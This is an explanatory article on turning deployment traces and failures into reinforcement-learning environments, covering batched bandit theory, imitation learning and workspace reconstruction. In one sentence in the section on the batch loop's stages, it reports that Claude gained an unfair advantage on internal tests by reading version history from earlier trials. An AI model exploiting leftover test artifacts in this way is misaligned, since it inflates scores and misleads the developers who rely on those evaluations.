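# Building reinforcement learning environments from deployment traces and failures

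## What deployment traces, training environments and the batch loop are

AI developers who put a language model into public use can log what people ask of it, what the model does in response and where it fails. Those logs are possible training material for a later model. A *trace*, or *trajectory*, is the record of one session: the request, the model's actions, the output of the tools it used and any replies from the user. In the *batch loop*, a developer collects traces, turns some of them into practice tasks and tests away from the live product, and trains a later model on the result. In the *online loop*, the developer updates the deployed model itself, directly and repeatedly, from the way live users react to it. The batch loop takes the longer way round, and whether it can keep up depends partly on how much of a real session survives the conversion into something a model can practise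 on. (In capitals, TRACE is a proper name: a 2026 Stanford system that builds training environments from recurring agent failures.)

### How an agent learns from scored attempts

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as reading and editing files, running commands, searching or clicking. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and runs its actions. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, provides notation for this process. The agent receives a prompt x and an isolated copy of a codebase. It takes actions a₁, …, a_T, and the tools return responses y₁, …, y_T. The model draws each action from a probability distribution πθ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁), where θ stands for the model's weights, so each action depends on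 the prompt and everything that has happened so far. One complete attempt is a *rollout*, which a scoring procedure then gives a number called the *reward*.

Training changes θ so that high-reward rollouts become more likely. The usual method is the policy gradient ("policy" is the technical word for the rule by which the model chooses actions):

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log πθ(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, s the situation, a the action and R the reward for taking a in s. A developer can estimate the right-hand side from samples by running the model and recording its actions and rewards, then adjust the weights to make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

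The developer runs a group of rollouts on the same task and compares their scores. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug ten times, and two attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.2, so each success counts as +0.8 and each failure as −0.2, and the update moves the model towards what the two successful attempts did differently. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment-building startups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and several said they want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

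The formula also requires *on-policy* data, meaning that the actions come from the model being trained. After a single update, the existing samples come from the previous version. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they therefore have to deploy each new version to users before the next training step. A developer with a training environment can collect new samples by running the new version there.

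### Why a trace is not an environment

An *environment* is a task with a starting state, tools that respond to actions and a way of scoring the result, which a model can attempt many times. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a code repository at a specific commit with a failing test suite. The files at that commit are the starting state, the operating system determines what each command does, and the tests provide the score. The scoring part is the *verifier*. It may be a set of tests, a check on the final state of a database, or another model acting as judge. (Usage varies. Barber and Denain count the task and its grader separately from the environment, while classical reinforcement learning puts the reward inside it.)

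A good verifier checks the outcome of a task rather than relying on the agent's report. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its session by saying the flight is booked. The outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A trace records one attempt, of unknown quality, at a task that nobody can restart from the log alone. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a single frozen demonstration". In an environment, a stronger model can solve the task again, and a developer can test the answer or set a harder task on the same files. The difference is easy to miss because the formats look alike. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) feeds records from OpenTelemetry, an ordinary software-monitoring framework, into reinforcement learning as sequences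 of states, actions and rewards. But its agents run each task repeatedly, and a reward function scores the runs. Without the reruns and scores, the records would be only a list of inputs and outputs.

That list also covers only one path through the world it came from. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuild apps from recordings of people using them, which are not strictly deployment logs. One recording might open on a home screen for Xi'an and another on one for Beijing. These could be two pages or one page with a city setting, and if the builder guesses wrong, the rebuilt app won't match the original. Practising in the original app is a poor substitute because live apps are hard to reset and an exploring agent may make real transactions.

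### One invented session, four uses

In this invented session, a developer at a small online shop types into a coding agent, "nightly export is missing orders, pls fix". The agent opens the export script, blames a time-zone error, edits two lines, runs the three existing tests, which pass, and reports success. The developer replies that everything after the first 100 orders is still missing. The agent looks again, notices that the payment company's web service returns orders in pages of 100 and that the script requests only the first page, and adds a loop to fetch the rest. The developer keeps the change. The developer never mentions that the columns must stay in their present order, because an accountant's spreadsheet reads them by position.

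The online loop would turn this session into *a reward on the live answer*. The complaint would count against the first answer, and the kept edit would count in favor of the second. Jackson and colleagues describe a simple reward of this kind for Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of being accepted. This method doesn't require rebuilding the shop's code or the payment service. But it reduces the developer's whole reaction to a number, and it doesn't show how the developer would have reacted to a different first answer. If the second edit had scrambled the columns, the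 developer would probably have kept it anyway, and the reward would not have reflected the accountant's trouble on Friday.

The session could instead serve as *a demonstration to imitate*. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to copy recorded demonstrations, without trial and error. Barber and Denain report that labs find it practical when good attempts are easy to get but a reliable grader isn't. Someone still has to decide which part of the session to copy. The full session includes the wrong time-zone diagnosis. Cutting the first half removes the developer's hint about the first 100 orders, so the model sees an agent go straight to the right answer for no visible reason. Either way, the recorded agent's skill limits what the model can learn by imitation.

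*A rebuilt environment* takes more work. The builder restores the code as it stood before the first edit, replaces the payment service with a stand-in that serves 250 fake orders in three pages, and writes a verifier that runs the export and counts the rows. A model can then attempt the task fifty times, and the builder can make it harder by having the stand-in time out on page two. But a builder who has only the trace cannot recover files that the agent never opened, such as a configuration file that sets the page size. The stand-in also lacks the real service's quirks. And a verifier that only counts rows will pass an export with its columns in the wrong order, because the developer never stated the required order.

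The second message is also hard to handle. If the builder moves its hint into the task description, the task becomes easier than the original, but if the builder leaves it out, the model never encounters a user who corrects it. A *user simulator*, a model that plays the user's part when someone replays a recorded session, can supply the hint at the right moment. However, the simulated user in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) asks only for what the real user asked for in the recording, even where a new agent's approach might have prompted new requests. It also reads every tool call, which a busy developer may not do.

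*A test item* is the same package, kept out of training and run against each new model. Anthropic recommends turning user-reported failures into test cases so that the tests reflect actual use. But the developer's unstated intent can make such an item unfair. Real requests are terse. The median task description in Cursor's internal benchmark, which comes from its own engineers' sessions, is 390 characters long. Anthropic's standard for a fair item requires that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and that everything the grader checks is clear from the task description. A test that checks column order breaks this rule if the prompt doesn't mention it. Adding a sentence about columns to the prompt fixes the item but makes it less like what the developer typed.

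### The stages of the two loops

The batch loop has eight stages: collect, filter, reconstruct, write a verifier, check solvability, train, evaluate and release. Filtering can remove most traces. *Trace2Eval* (2026) sampled 20,000 anonymised traces from a coding agent's live traffic in June and July 2026 and found that 14,603 concerned code. It selected 300 candidates that matched the mix of real requests and ended with 129 test tasks, about one for every 155 traces sampled. The last cut favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones, which suits a benchmark, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many of those traces could have become training tasks.

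The first step in reconstruction is to determine whether a session's goal can be reproduced on an isolated machine. *SWE-Together* (2026) screens sessions this way and converts the viable ones into code repositories with fixed software versions, executable checks and instructions for a user simulator.

Whoever misreads the original environment may repeat the mistake in the verifier. Wang and colleagues found an example in the Meituan app, where tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. A reconstruction they built for comparison switched the setting off at the first tap. A check on the final value passed this behavior, so training would have rewarded a tap that does not change the setting in the real app. Their own system replays the original recordings inside the rebuilt app and compares both the intermediate effects and the end result with the source.

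Checking that a task is solvable means showing that someone can pass it. Anthropic suggests a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader, and warns that zero passes in a hundred trials most often means the task is broken. Wang and colleagues use a separate model to remove unsolvable tasks, then have the model being trained attempt each candidate four times to see whether its scores vary enough to learn from.

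The model then trains on fresh rollouts, which are on-policy or close to it even though an older model produced the original traces. The age of a log therefore matters less once it has been rebuilt as an environment, which is a large part of the case for reconstruction. Cursor runs these rollouts in the same harness as its live product to keep training conditions close to real use. Evaluation needs tasks that were not used in training and a clean start for every attempt. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials. After release, users' sessions with the new model supply the next round of traces.

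The online loop is shorter than the batch loop because it uses the real machine and the real user, so developers don't have to reconstruct environments or check that tasks are solvable. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this loop for Cursor's coding agent. They collect interactions with the current version, turn users' reactions into rewards, update the weights, run test suites to catch regressions, and deploy the new version, as often as every five hours. Working with real users is a considerable advantage because Jackson and colleagues consider people much harder to simulate than computers. However, someone must still write the rule that turns reactions into rewards, and because a user reacts only to the answer on the screen, developers cannot compare several attempts at the same request from the same starting point. The signal is also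 noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see progress. They still train the model primarily in simulated environments and use live updates to address the remaining mismatch between simulation and real use.

### From customers' prompts to agent logs

The batch loop is older than coding agents. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors wrote the first prompts because customers seldom sent instruction-like requests to plain GPT-3. After that, most prompts came from people trying early InstructGPT versions in the Playground, a web page for using OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI showed these users a recurring notice that it could train on their data. It took nothing from customers' production applications, kept at most 200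 prompts per user and filtered personal information out of the training set. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and a reward model trained to predict contractors' rankings scored the responses. The test prompts came from customers with no prompts in the training data.

OpenAI took only the customers' questions. A request for a short story has no starting state and needs no tools, so there was no machine to rebuild. Agent logs contain much more. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a public collection of 635,886 sessions on GitHub, nearly all from GitHub's Copilot agent. Each log has the prompt, the agent's reasoning text and every tool call with its arguments and result, and sessions average about 45 calls. A log may include the contents of files the agent opened, and it records the output of tests the agent ran, so a builder can use it to reconstruct parts of the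 original machine. *SWE-chat* (2026) is smaller, with almost 18,000 sessions, but it has about 229,000 user prompts, or roughly thirteen per session, so a researcher can see where people objected and what they asked for next. The developers it recorded all opted into public logging, and *SWE-chat* cautions that such early adopters may not resemble other users of coding agents.

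## What learning theory says about updating in rare, large batches

A developer who releases a new model every few months learns from users in a few large batches. Medical researchers work the same way: they treat a group of patients, wait for the results and then design the next trial. In *Batched bandit problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues calculated how much worse this approach performs than adjusting after every patient. The difference is surprisingly small, but the result depends on assumptions that deployed language models only partly meet.

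### Independent trials in a few batches

A *bandit problem* is the simplest model of learning by trial and error. (The name comes from slot machines.) On each of T trials, a learner picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and sees a noisy reward for that option only. Suppose one way of answering a request succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Each time the learner picks the worse way, it loses a tenth of a success on average. *Regret* adds up these losses:

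R_T = T·μ* − E[μ(π₁) + … + μ(π_T)]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(πₜ) is the average reward of the option picked on trial t. A learner that uses the 50% method for 1,000 requests before switching has a regret of 100.

In the batched version, T trials are split into M batches, and the learner can act on results only between batches. For two options, Perchet and colleagues showed that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee, whatever the gap between the options, grows as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), compared with √T for a learner that updates after every trial. The table applies both formulas to a million trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

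| Batches | Regret grows as | Regret for T = 1,000,000 | Learner updates after trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 | never |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 | 2,700 and 139,000 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 |
| 1,000,000 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | every trial |

A few updates are enough because large gaps between the options are detected early, and small ones lose little reward per trial. In the three-batch row, the learner tries both options equally often, drops one when the evidence is clear, and in the last batch commits to whichever has the better average. Even if the gap is as large as 1, the first 2,700 trials lose at most 2,700 in reward. The noise in an average of n trials is about 1/√n, so any gap still undetected is at most about 0.019. A gap of that size loses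 about another 2,700 by trial 139,000. By then an undetected gap is at most 0.0027, and the remaining 861,000 trials lose no more than the earlier stretches did.

Perchet and colleagues estimate that a study measuring patients' infection status six months after treatment would take 1.5 years with their batch sizes. UCB2, a standard bandit algorithm, would need as many as 56 batches and 28 years. UCB2 generally had lower regret in their simulations, but with five batches, their method beat UCB2 on some problems.

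However, the batches have to grow. If a million trials are split into five equal batches, the first lasts 200,000 trials, and the learner keeps trying the worse option until it ends, even when the gap between the options is large enough to detect in a thousand trials. A developer with steady traffic and a fixed release calendar has roughly equal batches. The comparison with √T also favors the batch learner, because √T is the regret for the hardest gap. When one option is clearly better, a learner that updates constantly has regret far below √T. Perchet and colleagues' batch sizes for that case leave regret higher than the constantly updating learner's by a factor of (T/log T)^(1/M), about 42 for three batches and a million trials. Removing that factor takes on the order of log T batches, about 14 here.

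*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options K, which multiplies the regret by √K. In its simulation with three options and 50,000 trials, four batches did almost as well as updating after every trial. Letting the learner use the data so far to decide when each batch ends barely improved the worst-case regret. Under this model, a developer gains little by using its logs to time releases.

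The best answer to one request may be a poor answer to another. *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) covers the case where the best option depends on the context. About log log T batches still suffice, but the learner must regroup contexts as data come in, because fixed groups do strictly worse. A developer who sorts traces into categories once and keeps those categories across releases would have this problem.

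### Counting deployments in long tasks

Unlike a bandit trial, which ends after one choice, a coding session has dozens of steps, and each action determines what the agent faces next. For tasks of this kind, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting deployments separately from data. A learner that deploys a policy I times and collects B samples each time uses I × B samples but only I deployments. They call an algorithm with a low I *deployment-efficient*.

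BREMEN, a method from Matsushima and colleagues, learned to control four simulated robots from scratch with 5 to 10 deployments. An earlier method, ME-TRPO, used 100 to 300, and SAC, a widely used algorithm that collects one sample per update, used roughly 100,000 to a million. After each deployment, BREMEN fits several models of the robot's physics to the logged data. It then copies the policy that collected the data and improves the copy in small steps inside those models. With no limit on deployments, SAC needed substantially fewer samples than BREMEN, but it struggled to make progress when restricted to the same few deployments.

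BREMEN closely resembles the batch loop, since it builds a practice environment from logs. In both, if the policy reaches situations the logs don't cover, the environment is inaccurate there, and the policy can learn to exploit the errors. BREMEN updates the policy in small steps, which limits how far it can stray from the logged situations.

In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a minimum number of deployments for tasks of H steps in which both the rewards and what happens next depend linearly on d known features. The learner collects the same large number of trajectories, N, in each deployment. If it can deploy only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, it needs at least on the order of d × H deployments in the worst case. If it can deploy any policy, including random mixtures, it still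 needs at least on the order of H/⌈log_d(NH)⌉ in the worst case. The paper also gives algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of these minimums.

The reason is that a learner can't explore step 20 of a task until it has a policy that reliably gets past step 10. Each deployment pushes this frontier forward by a few steps. Extra data helps little because N appears only inside the logarithm. With H = 45, d = 10 and a million trajectories per deployment, the expression is 45/8, or about 5.6, before constants. Ten million trajectories per deployment bring it down to 5. (The value of d is only for illustration, since nobody has a feature list for a language model's tasks.)

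An exponentially large N would remove the limit, because the learner could try everything in one deployment, but no developer can collect that much data. Huang and colleagues note that the minimum number of deployments could also fall if tasks started from a wide range of situations. A builder can provide such starting points by restoring the files from, for example, step 30 of a recorded session, so that a new model can start there without completing the first 29 steps. The recorded model must have reached step 30 itself, so its ability limits which late situations a builder can restore.

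Other theoretical work is more optimistic. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, reports that under certain conditions about log T policy changes match the performance of constant updating, though current algorithms still change the policy almost once per sample. Huang and colleagues object that methods with few policy changes usually decide when to switch based on the data, which is hard to do when preparing a new policy takes a long time.

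In the batch loop, the model trains in rebuilt environments and only the finished version counts as a deployment, so most policy changes never reach users. This training can replace additional deployments as long as the rebuilt environments respond as the originals would have.

### Imitating logs and collecting new attempts

The simplest use of a trace is to imitate it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why this can go badly in long tasks. Suppose a model trained to copy an expert errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited. After its first error, the model is in a situation the expert never visited, and it may go on making errors until the task ends. Over H steps, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as H²ε.

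In a 50-step session with an error rate of 0.1% per step, the model has about a 5% chance of making an error. If it can't recover, an error at a random point leads to about 25 bad steps, which averages to about 1.25 per session. The bound is looser, at 2.5. If the model could recover from each error within three steps, the average would be 50 × 0.001 × 3, or 0.15.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, teaches recovery:

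1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

The extra cost is then about uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are recoverable, the extra cost grows in proportion to the task length H. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as H and the advantage disappears. The guarantee also requires roughly uH rounds, up to a constant factor.

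Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A policy trained to imitate a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. DAgger's policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger learned to get unstuck, but its early data contained many examples of Mario standing in the same place. Letting the expert play part of the time gave more varied data and raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030.

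*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth depends partly on how the imitator trains. With the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, and the same weights at every step, the growth is only linear in H when the expert is deterministic. Without further assumptions, collecting data under the imitator's own policy can't improve on this. When the expert acts randomly, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. The main results also assume that the imitator can represent the expert exactly.

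That last assumption may matter most. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied task length from 50 to 450 steps and found that imitation from logs got markedly worse with length, while DAgger degraded less. The paper compares this result with Foster and colleagues' experiments and suggests that the decline comes more from the imitator's inability to match the expert than from a shortage of data. Models that imitate human demonstrations in deployment logs often have this problem. In the online-shop example, the developer knows about the accountant's spreadsheet, but a model that sees only the session can't reproduce decisions based on it.

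Recorded agents also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that learning to imitate a noisy expert from logs alone can get exponentially harder as tasks get longer. Collecting data under the learner's current policy avoids this. On-policy data also helps when an agent carries its history from one episode to the next. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026), error can grow with the square of the number of episodes under offline training, but it grows linearly under on-policy training.

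DAgger needs an expert who can label any situation the learner gets into, and such an expert is rarely available in deployment. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that with language-model agents, the teacher model can also be wrong, and a mistake may be visible only from the whole trajectory. In the shop's session, the time-zone diagnosis looked reasonable until the orders turned out to be missing. DAgger can still work despite these difficulties. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a teacher model took over during some of a smaller coding agent's rollouts. At both 4 and 8 billion parameters, this beat SFT, on-policy distillation and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares groups of rollouts on the same task.

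For the batch loop, the practical lesson is to use traces as starting points and train on the new model's own attempts. A verifier can partly replace the expert by scoring an attempt's outcome, but the score doesn't identify which action would have been right.

### The bias in a log of failures

Developers have an obvious reason to start with failures, since a task the model already does well has little to teach it. But a collection of failures has a different mix of tasks from the traffic it came from. Suppose requests of type i make up a share wᵢ of traffic and fail at a rate fᵢ. Their share of all failures is

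qᵢ = wᵢfᵢ / (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

Suppose 90% of requests are type A, which succeed 95% of the time, and 10% are type B, which succeed half the time. Out of 1,000 requests, 45 of type A and 50 of type B fail, so type B accounts for about 53% of failures despite being only 10% of requests.

This can be a reasonable way to choose training tasks, because the failures are distributed in proportion to what there is to gain. Fixing every B failure would raise overall success by 5 percentage points, and fixing every A failure would raise it by 4.5. But training on the failures could damage something that worked. If A falls from 95% to 89% while B becomes perfect, overall success drops from 90.5% to 90.1%. A collection of failures contains none of the 855 successful A requests that would reveal the damage.

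Testing a new model on the old model's failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose failures are purely random, so that any A request succeeds on 95% of attempts and any B request on 50%. The old model would then solve about 71% of its 95 failures if it were simply run again. If it instead failed those tasks every time, it would solve none. A developer can find out which case is closer by running the old model several times on each task before concluding that the new one is better.

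The formula also assumes that the developer hears about every failure. If users notice 80% of A's failures but only 20% of B's, the log contains 36 A failures and 10 B failures, and B's share falls to 22%. An export with its columns out of order is the kind of failure that goes unreported, because nobody notices it until Friday.

Reweighting can restore the original mix of request types if the developer also samples successful sessions and so knows the failure rates. But it can't recover requests that people have stopped making because they expect them to fail. Suppose half of the people with type B requests give up, so the log has 950 requests instead of 1,000, and 50 of them are type B. B's share of failures drops from 53% to 36%, and the overall success rate rises from 90.5% to 92.6%, although the model hasn't changed. If everyone with type B requests gives up, the log has no B examples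 to reweight.

OpenAI had a version of this problem with plain GPT-3, whose customers rarely sent the kind of request that InstructGPT was meant to handle. Huang and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where patients may refuse to continue if an early stage of treatment doesn't work, leaving doctors without enough data on the later stages. A better model may bring the missing requests back, but only after its release, so each release can reveal tasks that the previous logs didn't contain. The online loop also misses these tasks, because a user who doesn't ask produces no reaction to learn from, though it picks up returning requests sooner. In either loop, developers have to look outside the logs to find the missing tasks, for instance by asking people what they have stopped trying.

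### From the theorems to a deployed model

The bandit results assume that the learner deliberately tries every option that might still be best. A deployed model mostly gives the answer it already favors, so its logs contain little information about the alternatives. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) makes the general point that learning from a fixed log finds a near-optimal policy only if the log covers what that policy would do. Rebuilt environments help a lot because a model can try the alternatives in them without showing users the bad ones.

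They help only as far as they are accurate, and inaccuracies add up over long tasks. Matsushima and colleagues use a bound from earlier work that puts a number on this:

true return ≥ return in the rebuilt world − [2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)]

The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ per step, and r is the largest reward for one step. ε_m measures how far the rebuilt world's responses differ from the real ones, and ε_π measures how far the new policy's actions differ from those of the policy that produced the logs. With r = 1 and γ = 0.98, which corresponds to a task of about 50 steps, the return can't exceed 50. If ε_m is 0.001 and the policy hasn't moved, the bound subtracts about 5. If ε_m stays the same and the policy moves by 0.01, the bound subtracts about 105, which is more than the whole return, so it guarantees nothing. This is a worst case,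 and BREMEN worked in simulation anyway. But training has to change the policy to be useful, and even a small change can remove the guarantee. The bound also assumes the reward is known, so a faulty verifier would add further error.

Tasks also change. Programmers adopt new libraries, and people ask more of a model once they trust it. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) extends the batched setting to adversarial bandits, in which rewards can follow any pattern and regret is measured against the single option that does best overall. Suppose T trials are split into B equal batches, and a coin toss at the start of each batch decides which of two options gives a reward throughout it. A learner that can't update until the batch ends can only guess, and it is right half the time. One option typically wins more tosses than the other, by about √B, so always picking that option would have collected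 on the order of √B × T/B = T/√B more reward. For a million trials and three batches, that regret is about 577,000 before constants, compared with 2,700 when nothing changes, and reducing it to 1,000 takes an update after every trial. Real changes are usually gentler. *Nonstationary Nonparametric Online Learning* (2019) describes the trade-off between these extremes, where larger batches reduce error while the task stays the same and increase it when the task drifts.

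None of these theorems includes a penalty for each release, although Huang and colleagues give slow internal testing as a reason to limit deployments. Suppose we add a penalty equal to 500 units of regret per release. For a million trials and a fixed task, the total is lowest with four batches, which give 1,600 units of regret and 2,000 of penalties. Even if the penalty is only 10 units, nine batches are enough. With adversarial changes, the total is roughly T/√B + cB, where c is the penalty per release, and it is lowest at B = (T/(2c))^(2/3). That gives 100 releases for a penalty of 500 and about 1,360 for a penalty of 10. These figures leave out constants, so the exact numbers mean little, but a small penalty per release doesn't by itself justify continual updating. Cursor's ability to redeploy as often as every five hours is most useful where users' tasks change faster than a developer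 can rebuild them.

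## Experiments that rebuild an environment from a recorded session

How much of a session a developer can rebuild depends first on what the log recorded. *AgentWorld* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes collecting logs for training with a proxy that sits between an agent and its model and copies every call. Each call becomes a *step record* containing the model's input, its output and a reward. In order, the records form a trajectory of states, actions, rewards and next states, (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁). Each record also includes its task and the model version, so the trainer can wait for a full group of attempts at one task before comparing their scores.

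In a small test, they ran a 4-billion-parameter model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and trained it on the resulting records. Its success rate on 100 held-out repository tasks rose from 5% to between 13% and 16%, depending on the training algorithm. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, which already includes repositories and tests. The step records couldn't have replaced those repositories and tests, because the proxy captures only the model's input and output text. That text includes a command's output if the agent passes it back to the model, but never the contents of a file the agent didn't open.

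### Restoring files from tool calls

That text can still contain much of what was on the original machine, since coding agents usually read a file before changing it. Terminal-Universe, which Wu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University described in September 2026, rebuilds workspaces from what the agents read. They drew 359,593 trajectories from six public collections and required each one's final workspace to have at least five files and 100 lines.

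In the first stage, *replay*, a program goes through the recorded reads, writes and edits in order. For each file that existed before the session, it keeps the earliest version visible in the log, from before the agent's first change. It leaves out files the agent created, because they are part of the solution. In the online-shop session, replay would restore the export script without its paging loop.

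Replay alone recovers little. The median terminal workspace had two files and no source code, and the median software repository had five files and 421 lines of code. Traces made up mostly of shell commands do worst because they show few file contents.

In the second stage, *completion*, an agent receives the recovered request and the partial workspace and is told to make the task "solvable, but NOT solved". It writes missing files, finishes partial ones and restores dependencies. It must not carry out the request, add tests for it or leave comments that reveal where the fix belongs. The median terminal workspace grew from 2 files to 13 and the median repository from 5 to 21, so a model wrote most of the files in a typical rebuilt workspace. Wu and colleagues inspected 30 completed terminal workspaces by hand and found no solutions in them. In 22 of them the agent had added only files relevant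 to the task, and in the other eight it had added substantial material that the task didn't need.

In the third stage, a judge model explores each workspace without changing anything and labels it sufficient or insufficient for the task. Among terminal workspaces, 40.2% were sufficient after replay and 93.5% after completion. Among software repositories, the share rose from 20.1% to 77.1%. The judge rejected workspaces that lacked source files, input data or configuration.

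These percentages show only how often the judge decided that a capable agent could make a grounded attempt. The judge did not check whether the project builds or whether the invented files resemble the lost ones. One copy of Qwen3.7-Max tried to make each task workable and another decided whether the first had succeeded, so some agreement was likely.

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 68,263 workspaces, about one for every five traces. They then removed duplicates from the same repository and workspaces that overlapped with their test benchmarks. The judge passed 37,273 of the remaining 40,194, so most of the reduction came from the earlier filtering.

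*Trace2Eval* uses a stricter check. It reruns the recorded tool calls in the rebuilt workspace, and a model scores how well each result matches the one in the log. The average is the *replay score*, and a score of 1 means the rebuilt workspace behaved like the original at every recorded step. When results differ, repair agents correct the files and the environment, then start another round if the budget allows. Replay can catch a wrong library version or an invented file with the wrong contents, but it can't check files or commands that the recorded session never touched, and a new model may well use those.

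### Posing new tasks in an old workspace

A rebuilt workspace is more useful than its trace partly because it can be used for tasks other than the recorded one. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the recorded session shows an agent restyling the navigation, buttons and cards of MirrorBrain, a TypeScript web application. Replaying the session recovered a working project around those changes, including the server, cache and test fixtures. A model then explored the project and proposed five tasks, none of which concerned the styling. One was to recognise development servers by parsing web addresses properly instead of using a crude text match.

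Wu and colleagues pose tasks in four ways. One, *Intent Recovery*, reconstructs the user's original request by combining the first request with later messages that clarify or extend it, and drops unrelated changes of subject. The model may use the agent's actions to interpret the request but may keep only requirements that the user stated. For the online shop, it would produce a request to fix the missing orders, probably with the hint about the first 100.

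*Single-workspace synthesis* produces tasks like those in MirrorBrain. The model proposes five per workspace, and Wu and colleagues use one at random.

*Cross-workspace synthesis* pairs two projects, one of which lacks something the other has. In one pair, the first project could generate encryption keys, encrypt and sign, but couldn't decrypt. The second could do all four. The solver had to write the missing decryption program, studying a read-only copy of the second project to find details such as the padding mode. The teacher model solved 49.2% of cross-workspace tasks, compared with 72.3% of single-workspace tasks.

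*Multi-round synthesis* adds a simulated user who makes as many as six further requests. In one session, the user asked for a sensor-data script to process only new readings. Hidden tests showed that the script was scaling the readings down, and the user complained that the averages were about half what they should be, without mentioning any tests. Later the user changed the specification, asking for a permanent history of alerts instead of a list that each run overwrote. In 69.6% of the sessions that Wu and colleagues kept, the agent failed at some point and then fixed the failure. Logs of real users also contain many such repairs, but in these sessions a model played the user.

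A separate agent, which sees the request and the starting workspace, writes the tests for each new task before anyone attempts a solution. At least one test must fail on the untouched workspace, which shows there is something to do, and tests that protect existing behavior must pass. The tests may check only what the request states. These rules catch broken tests but are less effective at catching misunderstandings, because one model writes the tasks, the solutions and the tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's tests may miss its own errors. Intent Recovery tasks had no tests, which kept the comparison with the original traces simple.

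### Training on the rebuilt workspaces

To find out whether training on the tasks improved a model, Wu and colleagues had the teacher solve them, then used SFT to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the teacher's solutions. They tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks with executable tests, and averaged six runs. The table gives scores in percent under one harness, Terminus 2.

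| Training data | Records | Score | Spread across runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 46.2 | 3.9 |
| Original traces, imitated | 35,800 | 40.3 | 2.1 |
| Original tasks, re-solved after replay only | 35,800 | 48.7 | 3.5 |
| Original tasks, re-solved after completion | 35,800 | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| Single-workspace tasks | 25,400 | 56.4 | 2.6 |
| Cross-workspace tasks | 3,500 | 55.4 | 2.7 |
| Single- and cross-workspace tasks | 28,900 | 58.4 | 2.1 |

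Training the model to imitate the original traces lowered its score from 47.0 to 36.7, averaged over Terminus 2 and a second harness, Claude Code. Training it instead on the teacher's new solutions to the same tasks raised the score to 52.1. The drop from imitation was larger under Claude Code (47.8 to 33.0), perhaps because the traces came from agents with different habits and tools.

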